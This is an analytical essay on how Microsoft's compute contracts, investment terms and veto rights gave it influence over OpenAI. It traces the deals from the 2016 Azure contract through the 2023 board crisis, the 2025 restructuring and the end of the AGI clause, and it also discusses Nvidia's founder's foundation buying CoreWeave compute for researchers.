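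The executives still hesitated, because refusing was also risky. Tanzer had noticed that OpenAI's people had been "across the lake", where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott worried that they would "storm off to Amazon in a huff and shit-talk us and Azure". He thought the lab was recruiting well and would become influential. He would have loved it to promote Azure, but was "not sure that alone is worth what they're asking". In Zander's worst case, OpenAI would leave, criticise Azure, and then share a major innovation with a competitor.

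Microsoft had partly created this risk by telling customers to choose Azure as OpenAI had, so they might well notice if OpenAI chose something else. A company that accepts publicity in exchange for compute gives the lab a little bargaining power, because the lab can later withdraw its endorsement, but this was not enough to get OpenAI what it wanted.

Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google, the competitor the executives had worried about less. According to GeekWire, Scott testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google when he wrote his March 2018 email about the lab's donors. Google also gave OpenAI credits and discounts, so another supplier found the lab worth subsidising. It is much less clear what Google expected in return, and its spare capacity and costs may have been quite different from Microsoft's.

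By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind. He told Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and DeepMind while they competed over game-playing stunts. He was now "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. In a memo to the board, he argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Zander had seen a similar benefit in 2017, but had not thought it worth $150 million. The next month Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, with exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence.

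| Proposal | Size | Loss Microsoft expected | Main gains for Microsoft | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 contract | $60 million at list price | $15 million | Publicity and a customer won from Amazon | Accepted |
| August 2017 request | About $300 million at list price | About $150 million | More publicity, practice at building on a large scale | Refused |
| Xbox proposal | $35–50 million in credits | Not public | OpenAI's technology for games | Refused |
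| 2019 investment | $1 billion invested | None as such: Microsoft expected a return | Exclusive cloud rights, a licence, a demanding customer | Accepted |

Microsoft was willing to lose $15 million for publicity, but not $150 million. It put in far more only when it could expect to earn the money back. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, noted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn much more from selling it cloud services than from its capped return as an investor. Microsoft later projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion it had committed by then, according to The Next Web's report from the trial, *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*

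Other things besides commercial rights also changed between 2018 and 2019. OpenAI had shifted from games to language models, which Nadella and Scott considered more promising than other approaches, and both were more afraid of Google. If OpenAI had offered the same licence for a Dota-playing system, Microsoft might well have refused again, as the Xbox team did. A lab that wants a lot of compute probably needs to offer rights to something the sponsor can use.

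### The Huang Foundation's gift

A donor can also buy compute from a cloud company and give it away. NVIDIA (2026) disclosed such a gift in its 12 May proxy statement to shareholders. The charitable foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, had agreed to buy GPU time from CoreWeave for universities and other nonprofit research institutes. The foundation had so far donated $108.3 million for "open science and AI research".

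This gift probably cost its donor a much larger share of its stated value than Microsoft's discount cost Microsoft. Microsoft supplied its own machines at less than half their list price, while the foundation had to pay CoreWeave, which presumably made a profit. Nvidia did not disclose the hourly rate or any discount. At $2 per chip-hour, $108.3 million would buy about 54 million chip-hours. The German and English model trained in Munich took about 253,000 chip-hours, so the gift could pay for about 200 models of that size. That would help academics a great deal, since they can typically use about four GPUs at a time.

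The foundation has to give large sums away in any case. US rules tie its minimum annual payout to the value of its assets, which are mostly Nvidia shares. Fortune (2024) reported that the foundation held $3.4 billion at the end of 2023 and would have to give at least $120 million in 2024, double the previous year's level. By March 2026 it held 58.7 million Nvidia shares, worth about $9 billion at the June 2025 price, so the minimum has probably risen considerably. The payout rule explains why the foundation gives so much, but not why it chose to buy compute from CoreWeave.

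Nvidia has several reasons to want CoreWeave to do well. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out. In January 2026, Nvidia invested $2 billion in the company at $87.20 a share. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) presents the investment as the latest of the "circular financing deals" that have fed fears of a bubble. In such deals, a supplier gives money to a customer that then buys the supplier's products, which can make demand look stronger than it is. According to the Reuters reporter Cherney, the investment made Nvidia CoreWeave's second-largest shareholder at the time. Nvidia had also agreed in 2025 to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, in a deal worth $6.3 billion. Cherney describes the gift as both a sign of Huang's generosity and another form of support for CoreWeave.

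The guarantee illustrates this second reading. If CoreWeave has unsold capacity, each hour the foundation buys is an hour that Nvidia doesn't have to pay for. If CoreWeave can sell all its capacity anyway, the foundation only replaces another customer, and neither company gains much.

Direct financial gain is a weak explanation for the gift, which is less than 2% of the guarantee. Huang and his wife own about 3.3% of Nvidia, apart from the foundation's shares, in which they have no financial interest. Even if the entire $108.3 million became profit for Nvidia, their share of it would be under $4 million.

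The more plausible commercial benefit is what Microsoft's staff called a "net-new audience". Nvidia plans to offer free engineering help to some of the recipients, as it routinely does for developers who use its chips. This help is valuable because many university groups have never run a job across hundreds of GPUs and can waste a lot of time on one. It also means that researchers and their students learn to write software for Nvidia's chips, and may want the same chips when they next have money to spend. Nvidia also supports open research under its own name, for instance with $77 million for Ai2's open models alongside $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

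Neither Nvidia nor Cherney named the universities and institutes that received the compute, and Nvidia did not disclose whether recipients had to accept any conditions, such as crediting the donor. The gift already limits them to one supplier, since they get time on CoreWeave's machines rather than money they could spend elsewhere, though some might have chosen CoreWeave anyway. The case for seeing the gift purely as help for science would be stronger if the foundation had let recipients spend the same amount on any cloud.

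## How a compute supplier gained power over OpenAI's decisions

When Microsoft refused to pay for the Dota project, OpenAI took it to Google. By 2023 OpenAI no longer had that choice, because Microsoft was its only cloud supplier and by far its largest investor. During the leadership crisis that November, Altman asked Microsoft's executives whom they could accept on the nonprofit's board.

Organisation theorists would call this growing resource dependence. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) set out the theory. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) traces its central idea to a 1962 article in which the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that A has power over B if A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. OpenAI badly wanted compute by 2017, but Microsoft had little power over it while OpenAI could still turn to Google.

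Two companies can also have power over each other. General Motors once depended on Fisher Body for car bodies, which it could not easily buy in volume elsewhere, while Fisher depended on General Motors as its main customer. The theory lists ways to manage dependence, which Davis and Cobb rank by how much freedom a company gives up. A company gives up the least by keeping a second supplier. It gives up more through alliances, licences and minority investments, risks still more by giving the supplier a board seat, and gives up the most in a merger. In 2019 OpenAI gave up the right to a second supplier as part of an alliance.

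The theory's early evidence on mergers and shared directors came from comparing whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for any single company. The theory suggests where Microsoft's influence might have come from, but only the documents can show whether Microsoft had any.

### One supplier by contract

In a March 2019 reorganisation, OpenAI's nonprofit created a capped-profit company as a limited partnership, in which investors (the limited partners) put in money and a general partner runs the business. The nonprofit controlled the general partner. The nonprofit also moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the new company, according to the January 2026 court order in *Musk v. Altman*, published by FindLaw.

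That July Microsoft invested $1 billion and signed a second agreement with both the company and the nonprofit. Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and would be the only cloud supplier to the two organisations. It also received an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, and OpenAI could not open-source the model during that year. OpenAI's founders had wanted to open-source their technology for the public benefit, so the agreement limited how the lab could pursue its mission as well as where it could buy cloud computing.

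Greg Brockman played this down at the time. He told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says Microsoft alone was at first responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership, a broader right than Brockman described. The CMA had read both companies' internal documents during a 15-month investigation. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI chose what to license and only Microsoft could sell it.

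The exclusivity term probably changed OpenAI's position more than the money did. OpenAI already had few suppliers to choose from, and it had now promised to use only one. It could no longer rent machines from Amazon or Google, though both still had them available.

Exclusivity mattered more as OpenAI's need for compute grew. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its control of the supply to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. It also found that Microsoft's conduct had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with certain companies that used other clouds. The CMA removed most of the details from the published decision for commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell how hard or how often Microsoft pressed OpenAI.

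In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's public interface. OpenAI seems to have given up the partnership to please its supplier, but the published text does not include the reason. Apple also approached OpenAI that year about putting ChatGPT features into Apple devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal.

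OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, meaning that Microsoft could not significantly affect its commercial policy. In September 2024, it named five critical inputs through which Microsoft had power over it and gave examples of Microsoft using that power. OpenAI got looser compute terms a few months later, so it may have had a bargaining reason to stress its dependence. However, Microsoft had acknowledged by then that it had held material influence since 2019, even though it had an interest in looking like an ordinary investor.

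### A veto without a board seat

Microsoft's investment also gave it approval rights over the company's "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire found in the court filings. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

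If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, the investors had together put in about $1.18 billion, with about $176 million coming from everyone else. A majority meant more than $588 million, so Microsoft alone could approve or block any decision on the list, such as a merger, however the other investors voted. The nonprofit still controlled the general partner, so Microsoft could not run the company this way and could only consent to these decisions or refuse them.

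The other investors could have ended the veto only by contributing more than Microsoft. In 2019 that would have taken about $824 million more. Once Microsoft had invested $3 billion, their total would have had to exceed $3 billion, and after the 2023 deal, $13 billion. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, acknowledged at the 2026 trial that the company had at one point contributed 98% of the capital, GeekWire reported. That is close to the share Microsoft would have had if its total had risen to $13 billion while the other investors added almost nothing to their 2019 contributions.

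Counting votes by contribution also explains how Microsoft could have a veto with a minority stake. Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" share of the company. The nonprofit and the staff presumably held much of the rest, but they had not paid cash for their interests, so those interests would not have counted in this vote.

The CMA found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements also let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Microsoft's reasons are not public. Davis and Cobb note that executives came to see a board seat for a supplier as a bad idea, because directors owe loyalty to the organisation they serve. A Microsoft appointee would have had to put OpenAI's mission first, whereas an investor deciding whether to approve a merger can generally consider its own interests.

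In March 2019, OpenAI announced that only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This safeguard applied only to directors' votes, so it did not stop an investor from blocking a decision afterwards.

The list of major decisions subject to Microsoft's veto does not mention research, and the CMA found that OpenAI decided which models to develop and what to study. The CMA described Microsoft's formal rights under the 2023 agreements as mostly typical protections for a financial investor. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval.

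An investor can use a veto without ever refusing consent, though, because the other side may offer something to get it. OpenAI made roughly this complaint to the CMA in October 2024, saying that Microsoft had an incentive to use OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA considered that the way Microsoft "may have used" its right was consistent with a high degree of influence. Neither the complaint nor the absence of refusals establishes what OpenAI would have done if it had not needed Microsoft's consent.

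Microsoft's best-known denial is Wetter's statement in a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) that the company had "zero voting rights". GeekWire reports this along with Microsoft's lack of a board seat. The statement was true of the nonprofit's board, so Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI. But Wetter also testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the conversion of the for-profit company, which gave it a vote on what kind of organisation OpenAI could become.

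### The next payment

A lab that expects to need more money later has reason to please its investor, even when the contract doesn't require it. Microsoft invested three times in under four years, and each round came with changes to the earlier terms. The figures below come from the court order on FindLaw, and some of the terms come from the CMA.

| Date | Invested | Most Microsoft could earn | Main changes |
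|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive cloud supply, a first supercomputer, an exclusive licence |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More computing capacity, wider commercial rights for Microsoft, some right for OpenAI to sell its own technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | More computing capacity, wider rights to OpenAI's intellectual property |

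Altman wrote to Microsoft's team in February 2021, during negotiations over Microsoft's second investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, he said OpenAI wanted to do everything it could to make Microsoft commercially successful and was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". He hoped "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and wanted Microsoft to be enthusiastic about investing again soon. The deal closed the following month.

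The email shows that Altman was willing to make concessions, though he may simply have been flattering an investor, as founders often do. It doesn't show which terms he gave up. OpenAI also gained from the final agreement. It could now sell some of its technology itself, and Microsoft's maximum return fell from 20 times its investment to six. But in 2016 Altman had promised Musk a deal with no strings attached, and now he was offering Microsoft better terms than it had in the draft.

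By 2022 the prospect of Microsoft's next investment was affecting OpenAI's internal targets. Mira Murati, then vice president of applied AI and partnerships, was asked in a deposition about notes she had made at the time. They described a $100 million revenue target as the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most that year. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott said OpenAI must reach it to justify the investment, which might be worth up to $10 billion. He had also told Murati that hitting the target mattered for getting more money from Microsoft, according to the transcript GeekWire reviewed. OpenAI expanded its sales effort and built up its business with corporate customers.

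Murati's notes are the most direct evidence that Microsoft's money changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but they are second-hand, since they record Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said. Altman also wanted revenue, and may have found it convenient to attribute the target to an investor. The notes are good evidence that staff believed the money depended on sales, but weaker evidence that Microsoft had made sales a firm condition. The target was only 1% of the investment under discussion, so if Microsoft did set the target, it was probably checking whether OpenAI could sell anything at all.

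In February 2022, Altman also told Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, about plans to reorganise the lab as it became "a more commercial effort", according to the court order. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control, to reduce the risk of breaking the tax rule against charities serving private interests. OpenAI did not carry out the plans at the time, and the order does not mention Microsoft asking for them.

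ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In mid-January, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked, "any preference on when we do it?" Nadella thought sooner was best, and the paid version launched on 1 February, about a week after the companies announced the $10 billion investment. Altman had his own reason to hurry, because OpenAI had reached its capacity of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people. He consulted Nadella about the timing, but the launch came when Altman had planned it, so the texts are not evidence that Nadella changed the date.

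Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, but its chief executive could state a preference about ChatGPT's pricing before launch. The nonprofit's directors, who were legally responsible for its mission, had heard much less about the product. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had no advance notice of its release and learned of it from social media. Altman said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about this particular release.

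Goldman (2024) reported in *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?* that a large part of the $10 billion took the form of cloud compute purchases instead of cash, so that money came back to Microsoft. This gave Microsoft leverage over OpenAI, which would lose both investment and compute if the relationship ended.

### Somewhere else for the staff to go

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove Brockman as a director. Microsoft had no role in the decision and received less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Five days later, Altman was set to return and most of the directors were leaving.

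Microsoft did not rely on any approval right for its part in this. On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea", and by the evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Microsoft planned to file them when the state office opened on Monday, then fund the company to support Altman "in whatever way is needed". On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman. He later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of taking in the OpenAI team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares.

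The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. On Tuesday morning Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any of them who wanted to join.

OpenAI's employees stood to lose a great deal of equity if they quit in protest, but Microsoft was willing to replace it, which made their threat much cheaper to carry out. They might also have continued much of the same work at Microsoft, which already had OpenAI's supercomputers and a broad licence to its technology. Probably no other employer could offer that. The nonprofit had moved all its staff into the company in 2019, so if the company's employees left, the board would control an organisation with almost nobody in it.

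Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, then voted to bring him back. Piedmont Exedra reported that he testified he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and that he called his reversal "a Hail Mary".

The revolt began inside OpenAI rather than at Microsoft, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. Brockman and the head of research had left by Friday night, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver", though it added that Altman might not have returned without the company's active support. That seems fair, since the threat to resign came from employees and Microsoft made it believable.

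The offer put pressure on the board, but it was also a fallback for Microsoft. Nadella testified that he would have preferred not to hire the team, but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse. Hiring them would have cost an estimated $25 billion, almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, and Microsoft would have had to spend the money only if the board refused to give in.

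On Tuesday Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith about a new board. The version of the thread made public at trial includes names that lawyers had previously blacked out. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Scott objected most emphatically to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, until Nadella pointed out that Gordon was a former Amazon director. Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

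Greene and Gordon had links to the two companies most able to replace Microsoft as OpenAI's supplier. If Microsoft wanted to stay indispensable, it had an obvious reason to keep them off OpenAI's board. But Google also competed directly with OpenAI, so a careful nonprofit might have rejected Greene even without Microsoft's influence.

The texts do not show that Microsoft could veto board members. Greene and Gordon did not join the board, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, later did. But the economist Larry Summers got a seat even though Smith thought he was "too risky". Altman asked "can you guys live with it?", and Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his views and that Altman had started these discussions. The CMA also concluded that Microsoft's role in choosing the board was not decisive.

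Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for OpenAI's board had a background in AI safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. This was a reasonable aim for Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake, but it was narrower than the nonprofit's. Altman apparently sought no comparable advice from anyone whose only interest was the mission, though the released thread covers only his exchange with Microsoft.

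Goldman recalled Nadella saying during the crisis that Microsoft would never be surprised like this again. After the crisis, Microsoft obtained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024.

### Looking like an owner

People had been asking who really controlled OpenAI since at least September 2020, when news came out that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the lab's latest language model. OpenAI had trained it on the first supercomputer the two companies built together. Musk wrote on Twitter that the licence seemed like "the opposite of open" and that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

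Microsoft's executives discussed a similar impression the next month. Notes of their meeting record a worry about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The judge filled the gap after "owning" with "presumably" OpenAI. Nadella said they needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". The court order on FindLaw quotes only these fragments. They show that Microsoft took the criticism seriously, but not that its executives believed they controlled the lab, because "effectively owning" could also describe how the arrangement looked from outside.

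Musk was an interested party. In 2018 he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", which would also have tied it to a single company, his own. Nadella testified that Musk never contacted him to object to the 2019 investment, the GPT-3 licence or the 2023 deal, although they had each other's phone numbers. Musk's description could still be right, and Microsoft did hold 85% of the investors' votes at that point.

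A lab may become more dependent on its sponsor if researchers and donors come to see it as part of that sponsor, because it then needs more of the sponsor's money to make up for lost recruits and donations. Brockman had told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and the founders had counted on it to recruit people who could earn more elsewhere. This effect is plausible, but no released document links a lost recruit or donation to the GPT-3 licence, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for the contract or the revenue target.

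Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on the $2 billion investment five months after Microsoft's meeting but did not disclose it until January 2023. For almost two years, people judging OpenAI's independence knew of only a third of what Microsoft had agreed to invest. Ordinary commercial secrecy could explain the delay, and nobody says in the released messages that the companies kept quiet to avoid criticism.

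Microsoft may also have held back to avoid looking like OpenAI's owner, which would help explain why it never used its right to appoint a director.

### What Microsoft risked and what OpenAI needed

Nadella argued that Microsoft had earned its rights by taking a risk. At the trial, GeekWire reported, he called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams went without scarce machines. The investment could have returned nothing. Bill Gates had wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself, and in 2019 nobody could have been sure he was wrong. Wetter put Microsoft's total OpenAI-related spending, including infrastructure and hosting, at more than $100 billion by June 2026, compared with about $9.5 billion in direct revenue up to March 2025.

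Microsoft had also made itself dependent. Nadella testified that it was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". While preparing the $10 billion investment in April 2022, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to end up like IBM, which had given Microsoft its opening in personal computers and then lost out to it. This concern would help explain Microsoft's right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. Nadella had complained in 2018 that Microsoft learned nothing from the lab, and now its staff could learn there directly.

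OpenAI depended more on Microsoft than Microsoft did on OpenAI. Microsoft could develop its own models or buy in expertise, and in 2024 it did both, paying $650 million for rights to technology from Inflection, another AI company. OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud supplier and needed Microsoft's permission to use another.

OpenAI argued that it could not pursue its mission without this capital. Brockman said in 2019 that OpenAI was licensing some technology to fund its work on AGI, and even Musk had agreed that it needed billions a year. The 85% figure offers some independent support for this argument. If it counts only money committed by mid-2019, investors other than Microsoft had committed about $176 million, although Altman had told Scott in 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million. No other backer appears to have been offering close to a billion dollars.

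This is a good argument for taking a large investment, but a weaker one for accepting these particular terms. Training a big model requires a supercomputer, but it doesn't require promising to use only one company's supercomputers or giving that company a veto over mergers. Microsoft would probably have refused to invest without some of these rights, since it had already turned down a deal that offered mainly publicity, and Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to its willingness to invest. OpenAI may have had no better offer. Even so, the argument holds only if the mission required OpenAI to build the most advanced systems itself. Someone who thought the nonprofit should mainly publish research or check other labs' work would have seen much less need for the money.

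Nadella also argued that the partnership had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world. Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants it had made or research or open-source technology it had produced. The nonprofit had gained a very valuable stake, but for most of this period it had little capacity to act on its own.

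Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. By then OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in a round that included several other investors, and Microsoft had replaced most of its exclusivity over new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. The CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft's compute.

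## Contract terms meant to protect the mission, and what became of them

As Microsoft's rights over OpenAI grew, a profit cap still limited how much it and other investors could earn, and the AGI clause would have cut Microsoft off from new technology once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI gave up the cap in October 2025, and the AGI clause seems to have ended in April 2026. By then OpenAI was protecting itself in a different way, by buying compute from several companies so that no single supplier could hold it back.

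### The limit on investors' profits

The cap on investors' returns was meant to apply if AGI turned out to be worth trillions of dollars. Investors would collect a fixed maximum, and the nonprofit would receive everything above it. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that it expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

Under the cap, someone who invested $10 million could earn up to $1 billion. If their share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it came to $400 million, or 40 times their investment, they would keep all of it because the cap would not have been reached.

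The multiples did fall. Microsoft's three caps totaled $92 billion, about seven times its investment. Microsoft had projected exactly that return, so its projection may have been the most the contracts allowed rather than a forecast of what OpenAI would earn.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, emailed Nadella, Scott and others about the cap on Microsoft's returns on 14 July 2019, about a week before the companies announced the first investment. According to GeekWire, she noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She was presumably comparing the $20 billion that Microsoft could earn with the companies' market values. Her doubts are more convincing than those of an OpenAI critic would be, because she had no reason to want a tighter cap.

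Her judgement was sound for 2019, but OpenAI grew so fast that the cap would soon have mattered. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Microsoft held 27% of a company valued at $500 billion, a stake worth about $135 billion. That is $43 billion more than its three original caps combined. The comparison is rough, because a valuation reflects profits that may never arrive, while the cap applied to money OpenAI paid out. Still, investors evidently hoped for profits well above the old limit.

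The cap on the largest investment had already become looser. Rising 20% a year, Microsoft's $60 billion limit would have reached about $149 billion after five increases and about $372 billion after ten. A limit that doubles roughly every four years protects the nonprofit only if the profits arrive early or grow even faster, though investors can reasonably ask for more when they have to wait longer.

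### The October 2025 restructuring

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan, which its staff called "Watershed", to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors would exchange their capped interests for shares with no limit on returns.

OpenAI needed money from a financing round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and the round depended on the restructuring closing by the end of 2025. The restructuring required Microsoft's consent under its 2019 approval right, so Microsoft could hold up SoftBank's money. But Microsoft also had a good reason to reach a deal, since its stake would lose value if OpenAI ran short of money.

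Microsoft and OpenAI had to decide what share of the new company Microsoft's capped interest was worth. GeekWire found in the court filings that Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122–177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A capped claim makes up a larger share of a less valuable company, so a low estimate favoured Microsoft. If its interest had been worth the full $92 billion, which is surely too high, it would have come to at least 52% of the company on Morgan Stanley's figures and 26% on Goldman's.

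On 11 September 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft would hold a 32.5% stake, and they set a 45-day deadline for settling the remaining terms. The deal closed on 28 October, two days late. By then OpenAI had issued new shares in the SoftBank round, which reduced Microsoft's stake to 27%. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had allowed the restructuring on conditions.

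Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud computing work, so OpenAI could take that work to any supplier without asking Microsoft first. In exchange, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times what Microsoft had invested.

Whether the foundation came out ahead depends on how well OpenAI does. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to those documents, OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could earn at most about $100 billion in total. If the company pays out only $100 billion over its lifetime, those investors could have taken nearly all of it under the old structure, whereas the foundation's 26% stake would now give it $26 billion.

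If the company pays out $2 trillion, the foundation's 26% stake would bring in $520 billion. Under the old structure, about $1.9 trillion would have gone to the nonprofit, later investors and staff, with the nonprofit probably receiving most of it. The change therefore leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI is moderately successful and worse off if it is wildly successful, which is the case the cap was meant for. OpenAI also gave the foundation a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up some of the difference. The 26% stake will shrink over time as new investors come in.

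### What the foundation still controls

Under the October 2025 terms, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its control never depended on how many shares it owned. GeekWire correctly described it as a minority shareholder, but wrongly implied that it no longer controlled the company.

Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a securities filing from February, supports this view. It includes Amazon's investment agreement with OpenAI, which defines an "affiliate" as an organisation that controls OpenAI, is controlled by it or shares a parent with it. The agreement counts the foundation as an affiliate and specifically excludes Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon. The two companies evidently still regarded the foundation as OpenAI's parent four months after the restructuring.

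The nonprofit had much the same power in November 2023 as it did after the restructuring, but its board still gave way when the staff threatened to leave. The restructuring did not make such a threat less effective.

A stock market listing would bring in many more shareholders with no particular commitment to the mission. OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary papers in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and moved the planned listing to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Brockman confirmed in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

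The newest account, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), puts the listing in the first half of 2027. OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected. Because OpenAI filed confidentially, outsiders cannot yet check whether the foundation would keep its power to appoint directors after a listing. New investors might well object to that power, and OpenAI's difficulty meeting its fundraising target makes it harder to refuse them.

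### Who could declare AGI

Besides capping what investors could earn from AGI, OpenAI limited Microsoft's access to it through the AGI clause. If the nonprofit's board declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose access to future models, so a company could help pay for AGI without getting to own or sell it. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs.

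Willison recalls a 2023 joke by the finance columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity. On paper, the cap and the AGI clause allowed something like this.

It was hard to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, because its charter defines AGI by comparison with human work but includes no test for it. The board also had an interest in declaring AGI early, since doing so could free OpenAI from costly obligations, while Microsoft had just as strong an interest in AGI never being declared.

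In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, which were about $100 billion according to documents Willison quotes. Microsoft's caps accounted for about $92 billion of that. Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay it in full, however well that system performed at human work. The test protected investors much better than it protected the public. It was easier to apply than the charter's definition, though people could still have argued about how much a system was able to earn.

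OpenAI could still declare AGI under the October 2025 agreement, but the declaration now required verification by an independent panel of experts. Even after verification, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

| Period | Who decided | What would happen at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, reportedly with a profit test from 2023 | Microsoft would lose access to future models |
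| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its revenue share and its access to research methods would end, but its licence to models and products would continue |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody, for payments and the main licence | Payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 regardless |

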